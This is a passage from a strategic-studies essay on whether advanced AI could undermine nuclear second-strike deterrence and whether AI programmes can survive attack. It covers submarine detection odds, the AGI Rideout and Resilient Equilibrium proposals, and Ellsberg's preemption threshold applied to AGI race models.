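Submarines are the hardest targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the problem in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The ocean is enormous, radar barely penetrates seawater, and the water distorts sound. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so one that escapes is probably enough to make victory meaningless.

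Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea, and AI gives its rival a 95% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the rival has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of finding all eight. At 99% per submarine, this rises to about 92%, which still leaves roughly a one-in-thirteen chance that at least one escapes detection. To be 99% sure of finding all eight, the rival would need a nearly 99.9% chance of finding each one. It must also sink the submarines it finds. With a 95% chance of finding each submarine and a 95% chance of sinking each one it finds, the rival has only a 44% chance of sinking all eight.

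This arithmetic is reassuring only if the boats' chances of being found are independent, and they may not be. The boats all hide by being quiet and deep, so one breakthrough in sensing could expose all of them. In the extreme case, a new detection method has a 95% chance of finding every boat and a 5% chance of finding none. Each boat still has a 95% chance of being found, but the chance of finding all eight rises from 66% to 95%. When the attacker fails, however, it misses all eight boats, whereas with independent chances it would usually miss only one.

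Winter-Levy says that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. These weaknesses affected much of the Soviet fleet at once, though the US never came close to being able to destroy all of it. The risk that submarines share a weakness is also a good reason to keep some weapons on land, where a breakthrough in finding submarines might not help an attacker.

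### Whether the oceans are becoming transparent

Most specialists who have looked closely doubt that such a breakthrough is near. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) considered AI along with quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar data would improve detection, and that the gain would be incremental. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Warming seas may even make submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound travels in the North Atlantic and the western Pacific and found that detection ranges were shrinking in most areas.

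In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. He argues that better sensors will probably help the side hiding submarines more than the side hunting them. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. Russian and Chinese submarines stay closer to home in protected waters called bastions, where their own aircraft, mines and attack submarines can threaten anyone who comes looking. Sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than off a distant enemy's coast, so new ones are likely to help defend bastions before they can be used to search an ocean. The United States also has fewer submarines to hunt with, with 50 nuclear-powered attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

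In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer sensor network, from the seabed to space, that China is building across the western Pacific. It could make those waters dangerous for American attack submarines. But American missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away, so the network would protect China's deterrent well before it threatened the American one.

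Other forecasts are much bolder. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University study, warned that by the 2050s it might be impossible to hide submarines from new detection methods. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. It describes how internet cables on the seabed could work as giant microphones, and how navies could send out large numbers of cheap drone ships with sonar.

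An attacker that detects something in the water must still identify it as a missile submarine and track it, along with every other missile submarine, until the moment of attack. Pimpale thinks radar satellites might spot submarines' wakes and lasers might detect submarines down to 200 metres, but concedes that satellites would only catch them occasionally. Underwater drones would have to do the tracking. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that these drones are small, have little power, struggle to communicate, and would have to stay quiet. AI could make them much better at operating alone, but it would not give them bigger batteries unless it also produced advances in other fields.

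### Mobile launchers, warning time and interceptors

AI is more likely to succeed against mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles around Russia and China. Finding them depends partly on recognising patterns in more satellite images and intercepted signals than human analysts can review, and AI is already good at that.

Even so, a launcher can move while the missile is on its way. If it drives at 60 km/h and the missile takes 30 minutes, it could be anywhere within 30 km of where the attacker last saw it, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the missile takes ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 310 square kilometres, and Pimpale says that a missile fired from a submarine on a flattened trajectory could cover 2,000 km in that time. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so the true areas are smaller. The defender can drive its launchers faster, since doubling the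 speed quadruples the area. It can also hide them in tunnels, hang netting over roads and build decoys. Nine convincing decoys for every launcher would leave the attacker with ten times as many vehicles to follow. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that much of this is cheap and simple, so a country does not need AI as good as its rival's to do it.

Launch on warning mainly protects missiles in silos, because their locations are known. Land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which gives the country under attack enough time to launch its own before they land. The faster missiles that make launchers easier to hit would also cut this warning time to perhaps ten minutes, during which someone has to notice the attack, decide it is real and give the order to launch.

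Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived the first strike. Suppose one submarine survives and fires 200 warheads. If the defence stops 90% of them, 20 get through. If it stops 99%, two get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 200 is only about 13%. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Interceptors in orbit are especially costly because most will be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay otherwise fairly pessimistic about deterrence, estimates that reliably destroying a single modern North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 of them.

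Fearon adds that even a perfect missile shield would not be a complete defence, because missiles aren't the only way to deliver a bomb. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a desperate government could try to smuggle in small nuclear devices. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

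### Why an attacker would hesitate

Fearon argues that even if AI could solve these problems, no leader could be confident that it had solved all of them. Like a disarming cyberattack, a disarming nuclear strike can't be rehearsed, and it depends on thousands of steps. If a plan has 1,000 steps that must all go right, and each has a 99.9% chance of doing so, the whole plan has a 37% chance of success. A good planner would build in backups, but would then need to know how well they work, which nobody can test either. AI can help run an air traffic system because the system operates every day and its mistakes show up, whereas a disarming strike would happen only once.

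He also objects to granting AI any power that physics allows, because every defence then fails by assumption. One limit is that an AI, however intelligent, cannot predict a submarine captain's route if the captain chooses it by tossing a coin in private. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that combining the data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, and Fearon's argument doesn't depend on it. Geist's other argument seems more useful. As Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises it, AI may be so good at deception that it works as a "fog of war machine", which would help the side that is hiding.

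Weisiger reaches a similar view from the history of war. He argues that often no plan can guarantee victory against a capable opponent, because the opponent avoids being predictable. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940, which looks like genius, might have ended with the attacking army encircled if the Allies had understood it sooner. A superior intelligence might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble. He also doubts how much speed would help. In Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets, and a military that fights at machine speed can still replace its losses only as fast as its factories can produce. His reasoning about nuclear weapons, however, assumes that they are easier to hide than to find, which is true now but is disputed for the future.

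Many academics and the US government also disagree about how much of an arsenal has to survive. Many academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, since the remaining 10% would devastate the United States. The US government has long held a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If an American president took that view seriously in a crisis, AI could make a first strike more tempting without finding every submarine. The president's choice would depend on what he thought he would lose by waiting.

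### If the gap is too wide for countermeasures

All these countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy accepts that the critical question is whether threatened states can adapt as fast as AI turns into military advantage. If they adapt too slowly, their arsenals will at times be vulnerable, and they may not know it. They would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but they might not notice that a rival had become much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected.

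*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has lasted partly because military technology improved slowly enough for rivals to respond. If the United States had had a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear-powered submarines, American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike. AI that automated military research could produce leaps that large or much larger. On this view, a nuclear arsenal protects a country only for a while. A country with strong AI of its own can use that time to make its forces safer, while a country without it falls further behind.

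The leader might not need to attack openly. It could build overwhelming conventional forces, wear down its rival's industry with attacks it could plausibly deny, and demand one concession at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. This would still be risky, according to the essay, because nobody can predict which demand would provoke a nuclear war.

The essay concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has far fewer warheads than Russia but can use its own AI to respond. So even on this rather grim account, China's deterrent, the one most relevant to the present race, probably survives. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might decline until it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed. The essay gives low odds to a strike on the weapons alone, and considers it more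 plausible that a strike would destroy most of them and a defence would stop the rest.

Pimpale makes the case on economic grounds. He thinks deterrence has held because meeting the six requirements was too expensive, not because it was impossible. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. But by the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country to develop and build. If its interceptors cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival could no longer preserve its deterrent by building more missiles. The other remedies would also be difficult, because the rival would have to sabotage the leader's AI before the gap grew too large, and the leader would gain nothing from a treaty.

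Pimpale's numbers support his case less than he suggests. Going from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold fall, but the tenfold fall he predicts would only bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. That would still be a big change, because the richer side could then outspend the other. But even a tenfold fall looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and development make up 28–48% of spending and administration 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a half and a third. To reach a tenth, the cost of making and launching things would also have to fall to between a third and a fifth of its present level. Pimpale has some reason to expect savings there, since a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 though its parts may be worth only a few thousand.

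His argument about speed is harder to dismiss. Forecasts that submarines will stay safe for 20 years are much less reassuring if AI does 20 years of research in two. The sceptics' best reply is that the attacker still has to build and deploy its hardware, while the defender can start with nets, decoys and less predictable patrols. This favours the defender as long as it notices the danger and has roughly comparable AI. For now, China and the United States both seem likely to meet these conditions. If one of them fell several years behind while research was accelerating, Fearon's confidence would be much harder to justify.

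### When leaders believe a disarming strike is possible

Leaders will have to judge all this with poor information. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what AI can do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a government may feel it has to strike first if it believes, even wrongly, that a rival is close to disarming it.

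Uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed can deter an attacker and still frighten the country it might attack. If an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each of eight submarines, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one survives to retaliate, and a sane leader would probably not take that risk. But the submarines' owner faces a two-in-three chance that an attack would find its entire fleet. It also doesn't know the true figure, so it may assume something worse.

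Mistaken fears are probably most likely early on. Horowitz describes how new technologies often go through a period of hype, when people overestimate how well they work. AI companies also have good commercial reasons to promise enormous power, since such promises attract investment. Mueller notes that even if the US government wanted to play down AGI's military promise, it would have a relatively small voice compared with these companies.

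## Looking for a survivable force in an AI programme

Nuclear weapons may survive a rival's AI lead, but they protect the AI programme itself less well. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks that the American and Chinese arsenals discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure. An attack below some uncertain threshold, though, would be too limited or ambiguous to draw a nuclear response. Against such attacks, a country has to rely mostly on its programme's ability to absorb damage and recover quickly.

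### What an attack would leave

Model weights are the easiest part of an AI programme to save. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would take up three terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer can keep offline copies in several places for almost nothing. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to the public in November 2026, so no attack could now destroy every copy. If a developer wants to keep its weights secret, though, each backup is another copy a spy could steal. Backups also go out of date. If an attacker corrupts a training run and nobody notices for two months, the developer loses two months of work however many copies it has.

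Data centres are much more exposed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site with about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Five American sites should each exceed 1,500 megawatts by 2028. Epoch, a research group that tracks the industry, finds the sites with satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment outside. The estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough for choosing targets.

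AI compute is less concentrated than these large sites suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, at 13 large American sites in late 2025. Roughly 15 million had been delivered worldwide. An attacker who destroyed all 13 sites would have left more than 80% of the world's AI computing capacity intact. Most of the world's capacity doesn't belong to the leading developers' research programmes. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 11% of the worldwide total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

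A government could try to requisition some of the rest of the chips after an attack. But other companies own them, some are abroad, and many are in smaller sites where it is harder to train a single large model. This scattering would hinder research less if it consisted of many separate experiments.

Sites under construction are also a reserve. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a country's total compute grew that fast, it would add as much in the next seven months as it has running now. Destroying every working chip would then set it back by about seven months, provided that construction and deliveries continued. The total may grow more slowly than the largest site, but an attacker who wanted a longer delay would have to hit construction sites and chip factories as well.

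Replacing the equipment in a wrecked data centre could take months even if the building survives. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating about 150 days after its roof is completed, which allows time to fit out the interior and connect the machines. New chips might take longer to arrive. Spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks that speeding up chip production greatly would require dramatic economic changes, so the victim would mostly have to take chips from other buyers. The United States could do this more easily than China, because American export controls cut China off from the best foreign chips.

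The power supply may be an easier target than the data centre. A site that uses as much electricity as a city depends on substations and transformers that are hard to hide. Large transformers are mostly built to order, so a replacement can take a year or more. On-site generators would help, but they would also need protection.

People are harder to destroy than buildings because they can move, but Mueller includes assassination and intimidation among the ways to attack an AI programme. An attacker would have to reach a great many people to erase what they know. Know-how also survives in code, internal documents and published papers, and spreads when employees change jobs. As AI takes over more of the research, a programme will depend less on its staff and more on the chips that run the AI. Losing a data centre would then be a bit like losing researchers as well as a building.

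### Why survival deters less than it does for missiles

A country that still has missiles after an attack can use them to punish the attacker. A country that still has an AI programme can only go back to work on it. (There is a partial exception, because a surviving model that is very good at hacking could help its owner strike back.)

Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt an attacker, while deterrence by denial means persuading a rival that an attack would not achieve its purpose. A resilient AI programme offers mainly denial, and only if it can still catch up after an attack.

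Mueller points out that denial works only if attacking is expensive. Suppose a cyberattack costs very little, is hard to trace and has a 5% chance of causing serious damage. A rival who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But a missile strike on a data centre is expensive and the attacker would almost certainly be identified, so even a fairly good chance of success would not make it attractive.

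The defender also has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can then target any weak point the defender has missed. Putting data centres underground may be pointless if they all depend on one exposed substation.

### When an attack would pay

If the leader in the race is six months ahead and an attack sets it back nine months, it ends up three months behind. How much the attacker gains depends on how much a three-month lead matters.

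As an illustration, we can assume that a lead brings real power only if it is longer than six months, because a rival less far behind can copy the leader's work in time.

| Victim's lead before the attack | Time the victim loses | Position afterwards | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | Victim 3 months ahead | No |
| 6 months | 9 months | Victim 3 months behind | Hardly; the attacker's lead is too short to use |
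| 6 months | 15 months | Victim 9 months behind | Yes; the attacker gains a useful lead |
| 12 months | 3 months | Victim 9 months ahead | No; the victim keeps a useful lead |
| 12 months | 9 months | Victim 3 months ahead | Yes, if the aim was to remove a dangerous lead |

"Pays" here means only that the attack changes who has a useful lead. A government would still have to weigh that against the risk of war.

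The last case is a problem for denial because the attacker gets what it wanted even though the victim recovers well enough to stay ahead. A leader 12 months ahead would have to limit the damage to less than six months to make the attack pointless. A bigger lead gives the victim more to lose and the rival more reason to attack. But if a lead had to exceed a year to bring real power, none of the five attacks would be worth making.

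Recovery time matters just as much. If progress is proportional to compute, a programme that loses half its compute for 18 months loses nine months of progress. Progress probably isn't quite proportional, and the real loss might be smaller because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first. If the victim can borrow enough chips after two months to replace half the lost compute, it loses one month of progress in the first two months and four in the following 16. The total loss is then five months instead of nine, so a victim that started six months ahead stays one month ahead.

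Such an attack is also hard to time. At half speed, the leader takes a year to lose its six-month lead. If it was four months of work away from AGI when the attack came, it would still get there in eight months, while the attacker would need ten. An attack that leaves half the compute running therefore has to come early, when the attacker has the least evidence that it is necessary.

### How quickly followers catch up

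A country that can quickly copy its rival's progress has a second kind of survivability, because it can recover from a setback without repeating all the work. It also has less reason to attack when it is behind. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology. China's priority would then be to steal American research, and bombing the laboratories would be counterproductive.

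Current estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and in which Chinese companies lead, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

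Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably a better guide to what a follower can do. Percentage gaps are even less helpful. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes a Stanford report that put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, but readers can't work out from that figure how long the gap would take to close.

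Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best recent case of fast following. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days. By then, American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, takes this as evidence that Chinese developers do not depend entirely on copying. The evidence is fair, but it can't show how much copying still helped.

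The lead can also reopen quickly. She cites an October estimate by the testing company Artificial Analysis that releasing K3.1 Pro's weights would cut the gap on its index between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three. By early December, EconoTimes put the model 11 to 12 points behind again, presumably because American developers had released newer models.

A follower's average lag may hide a larger lag in cyber capability, the field that matters most for a first strike. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, significantly below the newest American models at cyber tasks. In the same month, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 outranked an American model that had been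 at the frontier only weeks before in a general ranking of text answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness in cyber tasks. If so, followers may copy the skills that a leader shows to its customers faster than the ones it keeps back.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. If the leader keeps its best model for internal use, the true lag is longer, and followers can't learn from the model's answers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also predicts that closed developers will pull away in at least one technical area, perhaps by training directly on feedback from their users. Assuming that a rival can copy six months of progress in time to matter is therefore reasonable for today's public models, but optimistic for a secret one. Catching up also takes compute, so a country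 that has just lost half its chips might obtain the recipe for its rival's new model and be unable to use it for months.

### AGI Rideout

In nuclear planning, a country rides out an attack by absorbing it before deciding how to respond, which it can do only if its forces survive. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering the military capabilities that rivals obtain from AI. The strategy is meant to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible once advanced AI exists, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

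*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique, describes how the proposed strategy would be organised. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up the development of countermeasures. A National Intelligence Center for AI would monitor foreign programmes and look for dangerous military applications, and the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office would help coordinate the work. The strategy relies partly on the possibility that AGI's benefits will spread gradually and that fast followers will catch up.

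According to the critique, Rideout's use of intelligence is contradictory. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that governments can reliably tell when a rival is approaching AGI, yet they expect an intelligence centre to spot threatening uses of AI early enough to counter them. The second task is often easier, so the two positions are not quite contradictory. A new drone fleet, for example, needs factories and exercises that satellites can detect. But a new hacking capability may give no warning, in which case a response agency would start work only after the attack.

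Expense and delay are a bigger difficulty. The critique disputes the claim that Rideout is relatively cheap, and notes that protection may slow research. If dispersing chips and tightening security slowed a programme by 10%, two years of protection would set it back 2.4 months. In the earlier example, access to spare chips reduced the loss from an attack by four months. If protection brought the same benefit, a company that cared only about its lead would want protection only if it thought the chance of an attack was above 60%. A government has better reasons to accept the expense and delay, since protection might prevent the attack and the war that could follow.

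Protection may be useful even if nobody attacks. A data centre that can recover from sabotage can probably also recover from a fire or a software failure. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries well prepared for recurring AI accidents could outperform those that took an early lead.

The military half of Rideout comes closest to restoring a second strike. Making the AI ecosystem resilient strengthens denial, while countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons helps the armed forces stay able to retaliate. They would still retaliate mostly with the missiles, submarines and aircraft the country already has. Surviving compute helps protect these weapons, for example by finding weaknesses in their communications before an enemy does.

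### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to threats of sabotage. He considers resilience the most important of its four parts.

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They could cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and show restraint in using new capabilities so that neither expects the other to subjugate it.
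- **Intelligence and awareness.** Each country would learn as much as possible about foreign AI programmes, watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve its ability to identify an attacker.
- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep developing and applying AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- **Resilience across society.** It would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure. It would also strengthen cybersecurity, train people to cope with disruption, prepare essential services to run in a degraded state, and work on keeping AI under control.

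Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not remove much distrust. A government that believed its survival was at stake might well break one. But a public commitment could make a small build-up or an ambiguous accident look less like preparation for an attack, especially if the country had kept its word for some years. Hiding facilities would weaken this effect, because it makes promises about them harder to verify.

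He wants the whole arrangement to provide an equivalent of guaranteed nuclear retaliation by preserving the ability to respond with "a wide range of tools". If the United States responds to an attack on its data centres with sanctions, cyberattacks or missiles, it deters by punishment, and the data centres' survival is only part of the deterrent. Resilience doesn't turn a data centre into a second-strike weapon, but it does make the balance safer, because the victim has time to choose a response and less need to escalate if it expects to recover.

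American investment meant to avoid falling behind may look to Beijing like an attempt to get decisively ahead, and dispersing or hardening the data centres could look like preparation for a conflict. *Analytical Evaluation Report* makes a similar objection to Rideout, whose defensive measures China might interpret as preparation for a technological monopoly. Data centres fall somewhere between the two sides of Schelling's distinction between defending missiles and defending cities. Protecting them reduces the gains from attacking them, but also protects whatever offensive capabilities they are producing.

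### If a lead feeds itself

Both strategies depend on the victim being able to do something worthwhile with the capacity that survives. The anonymous critique of Rideout argues that they may not work if AI improves itself, because riding out an attack might only delay the point at which the victim becomes strategically irrelevant. Unlike a surviving missile, which is just as destructive a year later, a surviving AI programme may by then be too far behind to catch up.

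Suppose the attacker is three months ahead, AI then doubles the pace of its research every three months, and the victim follows the same path three months later. The victim stays three months behind on the calendar, but the attacker does three months' work at the old pace in the first quarter, then six, 12 and 24 in the next three. By the end of the year, the victim's three-month lag amounts to two years of work at the old pace. If the victim has also lost half its chips, it falls even further behind.

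An essay from RAND argues that governments facing AGI may not have the time to adapt that nuclear strategists had. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by RAND researchers in February 2026, argues that an early lead in AGI may bring only temporary gains or may reinforce itself until the leader dominates economically.

Mazarr's reply depends on his expectation that progress will be gradual, which is risky to count on now that AI research has accelerated. Copying gives the victim a better chance. A follower that steals the weights of a finished model gains two years' worth of progress as easily as two months' worth, as long as it has enough compute to run the model. But a leader that understands this will guard the weights very closely, and the victim can't rely on theft for its security.

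The victim may not need to catch up to avoid being conquered. If its nuclear forces remain secure, it needs enough AI to find and repair their weaknesses before the leader can exploit them, and this may be possible from some distance behind. Surviving compute would be worth protecting for that purpose, but it would be much less useful for keeping markets, allies or influence abroad. A country that expected a self-accelerating lead might therefore still see good reason to attack before its rival obtained one.

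## Working out whether a crisis would push either side to strike

A government in a crisis must usually choose between striking now and waiting without knowing whether the other side will wait too. Schelling's householder faces the same choice. In 1960 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, reduced it to a short calculation, which is also a good way to compare the recent models of a race to AGI.

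### The preemption threshold

Let W be the value a government puts on continued peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first. If it thinks the rival will strike with probability q, waiting is worth (1 − q)W + qS on average, while striking is worth F. Striking is therefore better when

q > (W − F) / (W − S).

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this fraction the "critical risk".

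Suppose W is 0 and S is −100. If most of the rival's forces would survive an attack and hit back, striking first is hardly better than being struck, so F might be −95 and the threshold is 0.95. Striking would then make sense only if a leader were almost certain of being attacked. If a first strike would destroy most of the rival's forces, F might be −20, and the threshold falls to 0.20. A leader who saw a one-in-four chance of being attacked would then have reason to strike, even though both leaders would much rather have peace.

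(The formula assumes that a government that decides to strike always gets its blow in first. If both might launch at once, with a result of −60 for each, the second threshold rises from 0.20 to about 0.33.)

| Situation of the government deciding | W | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's forces would survive | 0 | −95 | −100 | 0.95 |
| Rival's forces are vulnerable | 0 | −20 | −100 | 0.20 |
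| Rival's forces would survive, but peace looks bad | −15 | −95 | −100 | 0.94 |
| Rival's forces are vulnerable, and peace looks bad | −15 | −20 | −100 | 0.06 |
| Vulnerable rival adds powerful but exposed missiles | 0 | −22 | −200 | 0.11 |
| Rival's forces would survive, but the government has missile defences | 0 | −60 | −90 | 0.67 |

Ellsberg applied this to the exposed American missiles in Europe that Wohlstetter had criticised. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy the missiles on the ground, so they made striking first only slightly worse for the Soviet Union. But they could do great damage if the United States fired first, which made waiting much more dangerous. In the table, the extra missiles cut the Soviet threshold from 0.20 to 0.11. They also increased what the United States could gain by striking, which gave Soviet leaders more reason to expect an attack. An analyst who considered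 only the damage from American retaliation would have judged the missiles a small improvement.

The threshold also depends on the value of peace, W. Ellsberg says that defeats in limited wars, lost allies and uprisings at home could lower W, and falling badly behind in AI could do the same. A drop in W from 0 to −15 lowers the threshold from 0.20 to 0.06 if the rival's forces are vulnerable, but barely changes it if they would survive an attack. An AI race could therefore make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even if it didn't improve any weapons, though mainly where the forces were already vulnerable.

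If W falls below F, the threshold becomes negative, and the government gains by attacking even if it is sure that its rival never will. Its motive is then preventive, so reassurance that no attack is coming would not remove it.

AI could also raise F, for example by helping to find submarines. This would mostly benefit the country that leads in AI, while the low W would mostly apply to the country that is behind. This split is somewhat reassuring, because a government's threshold drops furthest when both effects apply to it.

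### How two fears feed each other

The rival is doing the same calculation, so each side's estimate of q depends on the other's. Schelling asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still drive up a small initial probability of attack, through what he called a "multiplier" effect.

For example, suppose each government thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will attack through accident or panic. Neither knows the other's threshold for striking first, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40%. One in eight such governments would strike at a 5% risk, which raises the total chance of an attack to about 17%. About four in ten would strike at a 17% risk, which raises the chance to 45%. That is above every possible threshold, so both sides strike, although neither wanted a war and the original danger was small.

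If the thresholds lie between 0.90 and 1 instead, a 5% fear of attack would not make either government strike, so the fear stays at 5%. Even one government having a high threshold helps. That government's fear of the other rises to 17% but no further, because 17% is far too low to make it strike. Ellsberg suggests in a footnote that reciprocal fear matters most when both thresholds are low.

A high threshold gives less protection against a leader who has decided that war is coming anyway, because he puts q close to 1. Arithmetic can't explain how leaders come to believe this. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) instead models how people make such decisions.

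Other RAND analysts tried to measure the incentives created by whole arsenals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) define first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower thinks a crisis would give the other a reason to attack first. They compare what a superpower would lose by striking first with what it might lose by waiting and being struck. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, by Kent and Thaler, sets out the method in full.

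The usual index of this kind divides each side's losses from striking first by its losses from being struck first, then multiplies the two ratios. A result of 1 means neither side gains anything by going first, and a result near 0 means both gain a lot. When W is 0, each ratio equals Ellsberg's threshold. Two governments with thresholds of 0.95 score about 0.90, and two with thresholds of 0.20 score 0.04. One of each scores only 0.19, even though that pairing stops the spiral in the example above. The index also omits the value of peace, so it would not change if one side came to expect a humiliating defeat in the AI race.

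Kent and his colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988. They found that simply cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might harm it, so they wanted reductions to be combined with better basing. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences on either side would generally erode first-strike stability. A defence copes better with the few missiles left after a first strike than with a full attack, so it improves F more than S. In the last row of the table, this reduces the threshold from 0.95 to 0.67.

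### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

In most recent models of an AGI race, countries compete by deploying an AI system first or developing one faster, rather than by attacking each other. The danger is that the system escapes control and harms everyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first posted in December 2025) reaches the most pessimistic result. In its model, two identical countries race to build AGI, and the game ends when one deploys it. Let V be the value of winning, k the cost of deploying, p the chance that the AI is safe, and D the loss to each country if it isn't. In the simplest version, the loser gets no share of the prize.

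- The country that deploys expects pV − (1 − p)D − k.
- The country that waits expects −(1 − p)D.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves pV − k. D cancels out because the catastrophe is equally bad for both countries. Each country therefore prefers to deploy first whenever V is greater than k/p, however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, k is 10, p is 0.8 and D is 1,000. A country that deploys expects to lose 130, and one that waits expects to lose 200, so it deploys. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the losses would be 330 and 400, and deploying would still be better by 70. A country that could ignore its rival would deploy only if V were at least 262.5, or 512.5 with the worse catastrophe. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the values of V at which competition makes a country deploy at an expected loss. With the original numbers, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and it widens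 as D grows.

Tan also gives a nuclear version, in which p is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. A state that waits gets 0, since both sides can retaliate and peace continues. The catastrophe appears only in the attacker's payoff, so it doesn't cancel out as it does in the AI version. The attacker needs a prize of 262.5 in the first example and 512.5 in the second. More destructive nuclear weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive, while a more destructive AI accident does not affect the decision to deploy.

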